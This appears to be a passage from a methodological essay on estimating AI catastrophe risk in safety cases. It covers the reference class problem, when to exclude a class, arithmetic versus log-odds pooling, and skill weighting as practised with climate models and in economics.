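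Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as the one that equates it with frequency. On the classical view, which counts equally possible cases, the probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If a probability is a physical tendency of some set-up, it depends on which features define the set-up. If it is a personal degree of belief, then either any belief is allowed, and the number is no guide to action, or beliefs have to match the known frequencies, and one must again choose which frequencies to use. Hájek's answer is that a probability is always relative to some condition, so an event has no single probability for philosophers to discover. He concedes that this doesn't settle which condition to use when making a decision.

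*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) follows Hájek in arguing that calling a probability a "credence", or degree of belief, does not solve the reference class problem, since one still needs to know which objective facts should constrain it. This matters for safety cases because so many of their numbers come from experts. An expert who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 has either used some reference class or needs to give another reason for the number.

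### When there are many predictions

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no statistical solution for a single case. Their new claim is that it shrinks when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. For example, two computer models might estimate each patient's chance of returning to hospital within 12 weeks. Each model in effect sorts patients into reference classes, and the two can be equally accurate overall but differ widely about individual patients. Roth and Tolbert show that this arbitrariness doesn't accumulate over thousands of patients, because the cases where the models' estimates differ can be used to test the models.

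Suppose that for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, the first model's estimates average 30% and the second's average 10%. The hospital then checks how many of those 1,000 came back. At least one model must be wrong about this group, because their averages differ. If 12% came back, the first model was off by 18 percentage points. If 20% did, both were off by 10.

The full procedure, called Reconcile, repeats this check:

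1. Choose a tolerance, ε, and collect the cases on which the two models differ by more than ε.
2. Stop if these make up less than a share ε of all cases.
3. Otherwise, separate the cases where the first model is higher from those where the second is higher, and keep the larger group.
4. Compare each model's average prediction for that group with the observed rate. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them misses by more than ε/2.
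5. Shift that model's predictions for the group to match the observed rate, and start again.

Every correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predictions and what happened (counting 1 for a return to hospital and 0 for none). In the example, removing an 18-point error for a tenth of the patients lowers the score by 0.18² × 0.1, or about 0.003. The score can't go below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert calculate about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, for a tolerance of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a starting score of 0.1 or lower. These numbers don't grow with the complexity of the models.

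In the four-class example, the analysts disagree about one deployment. Class D gives a 90% chance that it passes without a catastrophe and class A gives nearly 100%, so seeing it pass would barely help to choose between them. Ruling out D's rate at the usual 5% level would take 29 comparable deployments without a catastrophe, and ruling out C's would take about 3,000. Nobody would agree to run that experiment, and the systems would have changed long before it ended. That change would also undermine the guarantee, which assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases the models will face later. The tolerance is also a problem, because at five percentage points classes A, B and C would count as agreeing.

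The method looks more useful lower down in a safety case. A developer whose filter handles thousands of suspicious requests a day might have two models that predict which requests get through. The developer could have people check the requests on which the models disagree and correct whichever model is wrong. That would improve one of the argument's inputs, but not the base rate at the top.

### Adequate for what?

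An analyst with a single case and no repeats has to judge a class by something other than its success rate. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Parker (2020) proposes judging scientific models by whether they are adequate for a purpose. A model is adequate if a given kind of user, applying it in a given way and in given circumstances, would very likely achieve the goal. There is little point in asking whether a model is true, since nearly all scientific models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false.

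Scientists can sometimes reject a model because of how it is built, without looking at its results. For example, some climate models represent the ocean as a motionless slab, so they can't be used to study how ocean currents will change. In other cases, engineers test a model's components against requirements set in advance, such as that a quantity must stay within 5% of its observed value. A direct test is the best evidence, but it may be impossible or undesirable. Directly testing whether a model correctly predicts where radioactive material from a reactor will go would require a leak. Scientists can instead check how well the model predicts the spread of other substances elsewhere, but success is only weak support if the terrain there is simpler than the terrain around the reactor. Every reference class for AI catastrophe provides at best this kind of indirect test.

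A reference class can also be adequate for one claim and inadequate for another, so an analyst should drop it from particular claims rather than from the whole safety case. Freitas-Groff's 0.61% for past inventions is the lowest figure that a list of 81 can give under the Jeffreys prior, and reaching 1 in 1,000 would take at least 499 harmless inventions. An analyst could therefore tell from the size of the class alone that it is inadequate for showing that a risk is below the limit in the four-class example. The class may still be adequate for arguing that a risk of 50% is implausible. Similarly, a database of AI incidents that is uninformative about extinction could be a good source on small harms.

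Parker also points out a gap in current practice. The developers of a water model for the Rhine delta declared it adequate after getting satisfactory answers to a series of questions about its design and performance, but they did not explain why those questions were sufficient. A safety case that used a checklist to drop reference classes would have the same weakness.

### The models that warmed too fast

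Climate scientists have faced this decision. Research institutes around the world run their climate models on the same scenarios, and for years the standard practice was to weight the models equally, an approach known as model democracy. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that in CMIP6, the sixth phase of the project that collects these runs, 18% of models showed more than 5°C of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate of 3°C for the same quantity and a 90% range of 2°C to 5°C.

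The "hot" models had excellent pedigrees and did well on a range of measures, according to a 2022 conference abstract, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* In the IPCC report chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues attribute the high values in some of these models to changes in how they represent clouds outside the tropics. Modelers had made those changes to match satellite observations better, so an improvement in one respect may have made the models worse in another. Some of the hot models also matched recent warming and evidence of ancient climates less well than the rest.

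For global temperature, the IPCC replaced the simple average with an estimate that combined studies weighting models by their fit to past temperatures with a simpler model tuned to the assessed sensitivity. The result was 15% to 29% less further warming by 2100 than the plain average of CMIP6. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 04* explains that there was no robust evidence for narrowing the projections of some other quantities, such as atmospheric circulation, so for those it relied on the full set of models and expert judgment. The conference abstract treats this as an example of adequacy for purpose, since scientists discounted a model for one variable and kept it for another. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021) therefore overstated the change when it said the report had "finally buried" model democracy.

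Researchers who study local heat waves or crop failures could not use the IPCC's adjusted figures, which covered little beyond global averages. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warned that these researchers were averaging all the models and overstating the damage. The paper suggested an easy screen that anyone can repeat, based on the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Keeping only the models with a response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, the IPCC's "likely" range, removes 40% of them but closely reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections.

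Other climate scientists objected, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), who replied in a letter to the same journal, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) defends the hot simulations as answers to "what if" questions, and Forster and colleagues value them for insight into unlikely but severe outcomes that nobody can yet rule out. Hausfather's group, writing for Carbon Brief, agrees that the hot models are useful for studying such outcomes and concedes that screening them out discards information unrelated to their excessive sensitivity. For example, models differ greatly in their projections of drought in the American Southwest, mostly for reasons other than sensitivity.

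Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, cite an earlier comparison of methods for the objection that screening "may discard useful models". They kept 37 models and weighted them by fit to observed temperatures. Their average for the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide was higher than that of the IPCC, which they describe as excluding extreme models and weighting the rest equally. The two methods differ in other ways, so the exclusions may not explain the whole gap.

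Researchers can use the information in a hot model without accepting its speed of warming by comparing models at the point where each reaches, say, 2°C, instead of in the year 2100. A hot model gets there too early, but it may still describe a world at 2°C well. Researchers then estimate separately when the real world will reach that level. Analysts could treat the megafauna class the same way, using it only for what happens after superhuman AI arrives and estimating the arrival separately.

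Screening reference classes on past performance can also mislead, because a class can pass or fail by luck. In its previous report, the IPCC selected models of Arctic sea ice by how well they matched the record, and later work showed that natural fluctuations had distorted the selection. Many AI reference classes have short records, so the same mistake could easily happen with them.

Hausfather and colleagues would exclude a climate model because of its answer. That is usually a bad reason, but they can defend it because thermometers, ancient climates and basic physics provide separate evidence about what the answer should be. The biggest difference with AI is that no such evidence exists for the probability of a catastrophe, and analysts wouldn't need reference classes if it did. Without that evidence, dropping a class because its rate looks too high assumes the conclusion.

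### What happens when class D goes

In the four-class example, the arithmetic mean of the four base rates is

(0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.0253

or about 2.5%. Leaving out one class at a time gives:

| Classes in the average | Mean | Compared with the limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.53% | 25 times above |
| Without A | 3.37% | 34 times above |
| Without B | 3.37% | 34 times above |
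| Without C | 3.34% | 33 times above |
| Without D | 0.037% | 2.7 times below |

Class D supplies 99% of the sum, so removing any other class raises the mean by about a third and doesn't change the verdict. Removing D divides the mean by 68 and changes a clear refusal to an approval, so with this kind of average, choosing to exclude D amounts to choosing to deploy.

Excluding D also takes more confidence than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that D is irrelevant and would otherwise average all four classes. The reviewer's overall estimate is then

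0.95 × 0.037% + 0.05 × 2.53% = 0.16%

which is still over the limit. To get below it, the reviewer has to be about 97.5% sure. An argument that seems merely persuasive isn't enough to justify treating D as if it had never been proposed.

### Conditions for dropping a class

An exclusion with this much influence needs a causal reason, meaning a difference between the class and the new system that affects how the harm comes about. Roth and Tolbert recount an example from the historian John Hope Franklin, who was a Black member of a Washington club where most of the attendants were Black. A white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. She had used race as her reference class, although all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. The uniforms were a good reason to discard race as the class, because the club used them to mark who worked there. Similarly, an analyst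 would have a reason to drop class D if every disaster in it had started in a component that the new system lacks, but not if the analyst simply found "one in ten" not credible.

A developer who drops one class for a reason also has to apply that reason to the others. Freitas-Groff observed that asteroids and supernovas don't pursue goals, which is a causal argument against a class with a *low* rate. A developer who drops D because its members lacked modern safeguards should check whether the members of A had safeguards that the new system lacks, and drop A too if they did.

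Analysts should set the criteria before they see the rates, as Parker's engineers do with their requirements for components. Otherwise a developer who wants approval can find the class that stands in the way and then think of an objection to it, which is always possible because every class differs from the new system somehow. Analysts can't be fully blind to the rates of well-known classes, since anyone working on AI risk has heard about the mammoths. A partial remedy is to have someone outside the company write the criteria. Another is to imagine the rates of A and D swapped and ask whether the developer would still drop D on the same argument.

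Finally, the developer should publish the excluded class's rate, the reason for excluding it, and the estimate with the class included. Hausfather's group released the sensitivity figures for each model so that others could repeat the screen or choose a different one, whereas outsiders had found the IPCC's own adjustment hard to reproduce. Publication also keeps the class available for other uses. A developer with good reason to leave D out of the estimate could still plan its emergency shutdown around the kind of disaster in D, much as climate scientists use hot models to study the worst outcomes.

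In the four-class example, the analysts know nothing about D except its rate, so they have no causal reason to drop it. They have to keep it and find a way to average four rates that differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

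## How much does the averaging rule change the answer?

The arithmetic mean of all four rates is 2.5%, far above the safety limit. Many people who study forecasting would instead average the rates on a different scale, which gives 0.058%, below the limit. Both calculations give each of the four classes a quarter of the weight, so in this case whether the system is deployed depends on the kind of average used.

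### The two averages

The 2.5% comes from the simplest case of the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the estimates and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which can't be negative and add up to one. The logarithmic pool takes the same kind of mean on the scale of log odds. The analyst turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), averages the logarithms,

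log o = w₁ log o₁ + w₂ log o₂ + … + wₙ log oₙ

and turns the result back into a probability, p = o / (1 + o). With equal weights, this amounts to multiplying the n odds and taking the nth root, which is their geometric mean. In the four-class example, the odds are 1 to 99,999, 1 to 9,999, 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, so the pooled odds are

1 to (99,999 × 9,999 × 999 × 9)^(1/4) = 1 to 1,732

or a probability of 0.058%.

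The two averages differ by a factor of 44. The highest estimate dominates the linear pool, because an equally weighted mean of n probabilities can never be lower than the highest one divided by n. Class D alone therefore keeps the mean at 2.5% or more, and it would take about a hundred classes with negligible rates to dilute it to the limit. The logarithmic pool in effect averages orders of magnitude. The four rates are 10 to the power of −5, −4, −3 and −1, and the mean of those exponents is −3.25, or about 1 in 1,800. A few changes to the example show how differently the two rules react:

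| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 0.058% |
| Drop A | 3.37% | 0.22% |
| Drop D | 0.037% | 0.010% |
| Lower A to 1 in 100 million | 2.53% | 0.010% |
| Raise D to 1 in 2 | 12.5% | just under 0.1% |

Dropping class A turns an approval into a refusal under the geometric mean, but not under any arithmetic mean of these rates. Making A a thousand times safer, a change few records could confirm, has no visible effect on the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean to less than a fifth of its value. A developer who wants approval would therefore only have to find a class with a tiny rate. The last row is more worrying because one of four equally weighted classes could give an even chance of catastrophe and the logarithmic pool would still come out below 1 in 1,000.

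### The gap in real figures, and the trouble with zeros

The averaging rule also makes a large difference for the reference classes that people have proposed for AI. Using judgmental weights, Freitas-Groff estimated the probability of extinction in the first fifty years of superhuman AI at 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean of odds, a factor of 116 apart. If a limit of 0.1% applied to that harm and period, the first figure would be about 37 times the limit and the second about a third of it.

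The gap between the two means depends on how spread out the estimates are. For past inventions, where the highest estimate is about ten times the lowest, the means are 3.9% and 2.8%, so the choice makes little difference. For product defects, where the estimates differ by a factor of billions, the means are 2.3% and 0.065%.

Zeros are a further problem for the logarithmic pool. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other estimates are. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) points out that the rule breaks down if one source gives 0 and another gives 1, and suggests limiting all probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. That range may be fine for predicting rock types, but in the four-class example it would raise A and B to 1 in 1,000 and the pooled estimate to about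 1 in 309, which is too high to pass.

Freitas-Groff instead replaced each zero with the next smallest value. One table for the species class has 17 estimates, including a zero for the effect of introduced plant-eating mammals on island birds. Replacing that zero with 0.035% raises the geometric mean from zero to 1.9% and leaves the arithmetic mean at 11.0%. In the class of current AI systems, the geometric mean is almost twice the arithmetic mean, which is impossible for such small probabilities if both means use the same numbers and weights. Freitas-Groff probably replaced the zeros only when calculating the geometric mean.

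If the four-class example gets a fifth class with no catastrophes in 20 cases, the logarithmic pool depends heavily on what replaces the zero. Using the next smallest rate, 1 in 100,000, lowers the pool to 1 in 3,900, and using 1 in a billion lowers it to 1 in 25,000. But the Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff used for past inventions, turns zero out of 20 into 2.4%, and the pool rises to 1 in 820 and fails. The Jeffreys prior is the most defensible of the three because it accounts for how short the record is. The linear pool stays between 2.0% and 2.5% with all three replacements.

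### What each rule keeps consistent

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main mathematical conditions used to judge pooling rules. Both pools preserve unanimity, meaning that if all the estimates agree, the pooled estimate is the same. They differ on eventwise independence, which requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the estimates for that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both conditions.

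The choice of averaging rule matters when a safety case splits a catastrophe into several kinds. Suppose one reference class gives 1% for a cyber catastrophe and 0.01% for a biological one, and another gives the reverse. Both put the total at 1.01%, and pooling those totals gives 1.01% under either rule. But applying the logarithmic pool to each kind separately gives 0.1% for each and 0.2% in total, so the developer has cut the estimate to about a fifth by subdividing the catastrophe. The linear pool gives a total of 1.01% with or without the subdivision.

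A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), makes the same complaint with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives 32.5% for every outcome, which adds up to only 97.5%. One reader suggested rescaling the three numbers to add up to 100%. The author answered that an outcome's probability would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

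The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity, which means the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. For a yes-or-no event, and under a few structural conditions, it is the only rule with this property. Allard and colleagues credit this finding to Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). Dietrich and List note that without this property, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose evidence.

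Suppose the system in the four-class example passes the test from the first section, which a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes one time in twenty. Analysts can pool the classes and then update on the result, or update each class and then pool. The logarithmic pool gives a probability of danger of about 1 in 35,000 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.130% if they pool first and 0.140% if they update first. This inconsistency is small compared with the factor of 44 between the two pools' estimates before the test.

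In a forum discussion of the two rules, one critic of the logarithmic pool argued that the linear pool's dependence on order isn't a flaw, because evidence should change the weights as well as the estimates. The chance of passing the test was 90.5% under class D's rate and nearly 100% under the others, so passing is slight evidence against D. If the analysts therefore lower D's weight from 25% to 23.2%, the linear pool gives 0.130% whether they average before or after updating on the test result.

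### The forecasting record

The best argument for the logarithmic pool is that it has predicted ordinary events well. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a version of it on more than 1,300 forecasters answering questions about world politics, and it beat both the average and the median probability. A later comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so weighting by recency made more difference than the choice of rule.

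Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, based on these two evaluations.

Satopää and colleagues also "extremized" the result by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Forecasters tend to compress their probabilities towards the middle of the scale, and each has only part of the available information. If ten people with different evidence all say 70%, their combined evidence probably justifies more than 70%.

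The right amount of extremizing varies a lot. According to the post *Aggregating forecasts*, the best powers for Satopää and colleagues' data ranged from 1.161 to 3.921, and the researchers had fitted them to that same data. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 made the pooled forecasts worse and 1.5 made recent ones slightly better. In the four-class example, powers in that first range would turn 1 in 1,700 into anything from 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 5 trillion. Extremizing corrects for cautious forecasters, and there is no reason to think a base rate is too cautious.

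Recent work with language models is less favorable to the logarithmic pool. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, they found a pair of weaker models whose combined forecasts matched or beat those of the strongest model. They combined the forecasts with a linear pool, using weights learned from earlier questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined five runs of one system on each question and found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

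That paper also shows where the logarithmic pool's advantage can come from. The system records a forecast of 50% when a run crashes. One crash in five runs lowers a 95% forecast by about nine percentage points if the forecasts are averaged arithmetically, but by only four if their log odds are averaged. The log odds of 50% are zero, so a crashed run counts almost as an abstention in the logarithmic pool. This suits questions where 50% is a sensible starting point, but hardly anyone would start there for a catastrophe.

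There are two other reasons to doubt that the record carries over to safety cases. The Metaculus forecasts in the comparison ran from 1% to 99%, so none were close to the rates of classes A, B and C. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors at low probabilities. If the true probability of an event is 2.5%, a forecaster who gives 0.058% has an expected score only 0.0006 worse than one who gives 2.5%, less than a tenth of the gap between the two rules on Metaculus. A rule could therefore score well while understating rare risks by a factor of 44.

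### Opinions about one event, or rival rates

The more basic problem is that base rates differ from forecasts. A forecaster's probability is meant to reflect everything they know, and an extreme one is often a sign of better information. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same stream of news and stop at different times without knowing who stopped last. Those who stopped later tended to have more extreme probabilities, and averaging log odds worked better because it gave those probabilities more influence.

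Class A's rate is as low as 1 in 100,000 because catastrophes were rare among its members, which doesn't indicate that A resembles the new system more closely than D does. The post has a good example of a tiny probability that doesn't require special knowledge. One expert gives every sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about 1 in a million. Another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance, and only this second expert claims to know something about the coin.

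*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds is exact if, for example, two sources repeat the same evidence. If the sources have independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%, the correct odds are the product of the sources' odds, with no root taken. For the four classes, that would give 1 in 9 trillion, which shows how badly this condition fits base rates. The arithmetic mean is exact when only one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which.

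Reference classes mostly fit that last description. They are rival hypotheses about the system's true rate of catastrophe, and the law of total probability then fixes how to combine them:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(class i gives the right rate) × P(catastrophe if it does)

This is the linear pool, with each hypothesis weighted by its probability. In 400,000 deployments, with 100,000 at each of the four rates, the expected number of catastrophes is 1 + 10 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,111, or 2.5% of deployments. A regulator who relied on the logarithmic pool would expect 231.

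Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair compromise between people, but not epistemically. Their conclusion applies to people with evidence about the same event, so it doesn't conflict with the formula above. Allard and colleagues describe the linear pool as a mixture of different populations and reject it for geology, where the sources give partial information about a single object. The reference class problem, by contrast, is that we don't know which population a new AI system belongs to.

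Sevilla makes the same exception, recommending the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. In the comments, a reader asked about estimates of extinction risk that differ by many orders of magnitude because they fit different distributions to the same data. Sevilla again preferred the arithmetic mean, because most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility that the worst distribution is right, but wanted both averages reported. The reader still favored the median, which in the four-class example is 0.055%, almost the same as the result of the logarithmic pool.

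A defender of the logarithmic pool could reply that none of the four classes has to be exactly right, and that each may be a rough measurement of a true rate somewhere in between. If the measurements are independent and their errors are normally distributed in orders of magnitude, the best single guess at the rate is the geometric mean, about 1 in 1,700. But four measurements that disagree this much leave a standard error of nearly 0.9 orders of magnitude, so the true rate could easily be seven times higher or lower. The probability of a catastrophe is the average over all the possible rates, and the higher ones raise it more than the lower ones reduce it. That average is roughly 0.4%, still four times the limit. Even under the assumptions that suit it best, the geometric mean understates the probability of a catastrophe, because it estimates the middle of the range of possible rates.

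The arithmetic mean can still be badly wrong when an estimate deserves little credence. Another reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believed it would buy a lot of tickets. A further reply used similar numbers for ten people estimating the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate the chance of the sequence occurring at random, but the tenth has looked it up in a database and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

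The tenth person should get almost no weight in the lottery example and nearly all of it in the virus example. The analysts can't tell from the numbers alone which of these situations they are in, and switching to a geometric mean would only hide the question. Class D gets a quarter of the weight in the four-class example only because there are four classes.

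## Should classes with a better record count for more?

If past predictions from classes like D were accurate, D should get more than a quarter of the weight, and less if they were inaccurate. Skill weighting applies this idea by giving more weight to the members of an ensemble that have matched observations better. An ensemble is a set of models or reference classes that analysts use together to estimate the same quantity. Climate scientists have developed the method furthest, and some have also shown how it can go wrong.

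### The assumptions behind equal weights

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, list four assumptions that scientists make when they give every climate model one vote:

- The models are reasonably independent.
- They are equally plausible.
- Their results lie around the truth.
- The range of their results matches the real uncertainty.

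Knutti and colleagues reject all four. Many models share ideas or large parts of their code, and some reproduce today's climate much worse than others. If all the models have the same flaw, their average has it too. The range can be too narrow because every model leaves out the same process, or too wide because it includes plainly unrealistic models (the paper's extreme example is a model of Venus).

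Reference classes for AI don't meet these assumptions any better. People propose a class because it comes to mind or supports their argument, and the resulting rates could all be too high or all too low.

Equal weighting has lasted anyway, partly because nobody can check a projection for 2100 the way forecasters check yesterday's forecast. It is also easier politically, since some people consider it inappropriate for an international assessment to exclude models. Climate scientists still describe the state of the field differently. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (2026) calls it widely accepted that reliable results need weights for performance and independence, while Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, write that model democracy (equal weighting) persists despite the evidence against it.

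### From distance to weight

Like Parker, Knutti and colleagues judge models for a particular purpose, in this case predicting the sea ice that remains in the Arctic each September. They compared every model with observations on four measures: the average extent of the ice, its trend, the average temperature in each month, and how much temperatures vary from year to year. Together these give a distance D between the model and reality. The skill part of the weight is then proportional to

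exp(−D² / σ_D²)

(The full formula also divides by a correction for similar models.) A model that matches the observations perfectly has D = 0 and scores 1. At a distance equal to σ_D the score is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.018. The constant σ_D therefore controls how quickly the score falls with distance. A very large value makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to a few models.

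The team chose σ_D using a perfect-model test. They treated one model as the truth and its simulated past as the observations, weighted the other models by their distance from it, and compared the weighted projection with that model's simulated future. They repeated this with each model as the truth.

A small σ_D gave the best correlation between the predicted and the "true" sea ice. But correlation doesn't show whether the uncertainty ranges are wide enough, so Knutti and colleagues also counted how often the truth fell inside the predicted 5–95% range. It should do so about 90% of the time, but did so less often when σ_D was below 0.37, so they used 0.37. When they kept only one model per institution, so that near-copies couldn't predict each other, the test gave 0.57 instead, which made the uncertainty ranges about 20% wider. The choice of σ_D has a larger effect on the weights of individual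 models. A model at a distance of 0.74 gets 5% as much weight as one at a distance of 0.37 when σ_D is 0.37, and 28% as much when σ_D is 0.57.

The weights changed the sea ice projection a great deal. Some of the models have almost no September ice today, and others have more in 2100 than the Arctic has now, so the unweighted range was inconclusive. The weighted models project a nearly ice-free September by 2100 under moderate emissions, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometers. Weighting by any one of the four measures alone gave a decline similar to or faster than the one from equal weights. The argument for weighting is strong here because a model with almost no September ice today can't show how the Arctic's remaining ice will melt.

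Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues applied the method to global temperature in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (2020), using 33 models from the generation that included the "hot" ones. Under high emissions, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and the last two decades of this century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C and narrowed the likely range by 13%. Compared with equal weighting, the best model got about four times the weight, and the three worst each got less than a twentieth.

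Brunner and colleagues tested the weighting by treating each of 27 previous-generation climate models as the truth. Weighting typically improved a standard score for probability forecasts by 12% to 22%, but in about 15% of cases it made the score worse, by up to a quarter. The worst result came from a model whose past record suggested slow warming but which then warmed faster than average. The largest improvements often came from models far from the others. Brunner and colleagues consider such models a poor guide to the real climate, so the average gain may overstate how much weighting improves real forecasts.

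### When the weights are wrong

The best-known warning against weighting forecasts by past skill came from seasonal forecasting, where scientists can check their weights against what happened. *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* (Weigel) describes a test of two forecasting systems with 40 years of retrospective forecasts. An equally weighted mix did better than either system alone. Weights fitted to all 40 years did better still, but weights fitted to less than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

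In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) studied this question for climate models. They combined two simple imaginary models whose errors they could set, and compared equal weights with the best possible, worst possible and random weights. They found that wrong weights can lose more information than the best weights gain, particularly when natural fluctuations are large.

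A stripped-down version shows why. Suppose two models have independent errors that average zero, with mean squared errors of a and b. If the first gets weight w, the mean squared error of the mix is

w²a + (1 − w)²b

Equal weights give an error of (a + b) / 4, or 0.75a if b is twice a. The best weights, two thirds and one third, reduce this to 0.67a, an 11% improvement. Mistaking which model is better and swapping these weights raises the error to a, 33% worse than with equal weights. Compared with equal weights, for any a and b, swapping the best weights adds exactly three times as much error as using them correctly removes.

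Random weights increase the error by a third on average compared with equal weights. The best weights can reduce it by that much only if one model's mean squared error is nearly four times the other's. Natural fluctuations add the same noise to both models, which brings the ratio of their errors closer to one and leaves less to gain from weighting.

Weigel adds several reasons to expect the weights to be wrong in climate science. Modelers have already used the observations to tune their models, so a good match is weaker evidence that a model is accurate. The models that do best in today's climate may not do best in a warmer one, where processes that are minor now could become important. Even today, which model does best depends on the variable, the region and the measure of skill.

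Knutti, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, and the rest of the 2017 team give a partial reply. They argue that the danger is serious only if there are few models, or if a few models get most of the weight for reasons unrelated to the projection. With dozens of models, weights based on an irrelevant measure are in effect random, and the errors mostly cancel out. They agree that equal weights may be safest when nobody knows which measures matter, but they think scientists should worry just as much about not weighting when they know that poor models are distorting the result.

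That reply doesn't help with reference classes, because there are so few of them. In the four-class example, random weights would give an arithmetic mean between 0.2% and 6.3% nine times out of ten. Weighting by an irrelevant measure of skill could therefore change the estimate by a factor of thirty.

### Skill weights against new data

Recent work partly supports both sides. O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues compared five methods and found, in another test with simulated truths, that using past observations to adjust projections for Europe made them more accurate. Verjans, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Large potential of performance-based model weighting to improve decadal climate forecast skill*, ran both kinds of test on forecasts of sea-surface temperature up to a decade ahead. Weighting brought large improvements with more than 300 simulated truths, and significant but considerably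 smaller ones with 95 years of real observations. They say this is partly because the weighted and unweighted forecasts were similar, and partly because even 95 years is a small sample for judging decade-long forecasts.

A more serious problem was in the temperature records that scientists had used to give the hot models less weight. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to remove natural fluctuations from the observed warming. They found that these fluctuations had held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, the period used for an influential earlier estimate. This made fast-warming models look worse than they were. Estimates of the transient climate response, the measure in Hausfather's screen, were about 0.3°C too low when based on those years.

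Using data up to 2024 and satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth, the team gets a range of 1.9°C to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2°C to 2.4°C. Gyuleva said of the choice of years, "It was really bad luck" (Aris, 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more*). Aris also reports that Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, is not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good yardstick, so the team's range may change again.

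Brunner and colleagues based half of their performance score on the temperature trend between 1980 and 2014, so their lower projection probably has some of the same bias. They added other measures because they knew the trend was noisy. Their method passed a perfect-model test, but that does not rule out the bias, because the test measures average performance over many simulated pasts and the real world provides only one. A handful of AI incidents can also mislead people about which reference classes to trust, since even 34 years of global temperature readings can mislead experts about which climate models to trust.

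### The same puzzle in economics

Economists found decades ago that a simple average of forecasts often beats a combination with carefully estimated weights, even though those weights are supposed to be optimal. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from a limited number of past forecasts. They support this with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. Standard proofs that the weights are optimal treat them as fixed numbers. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that when the weights are estimated, the combined forecast can be biased even if none of the original forecasts are, and it varies more than it would with fixed weights.

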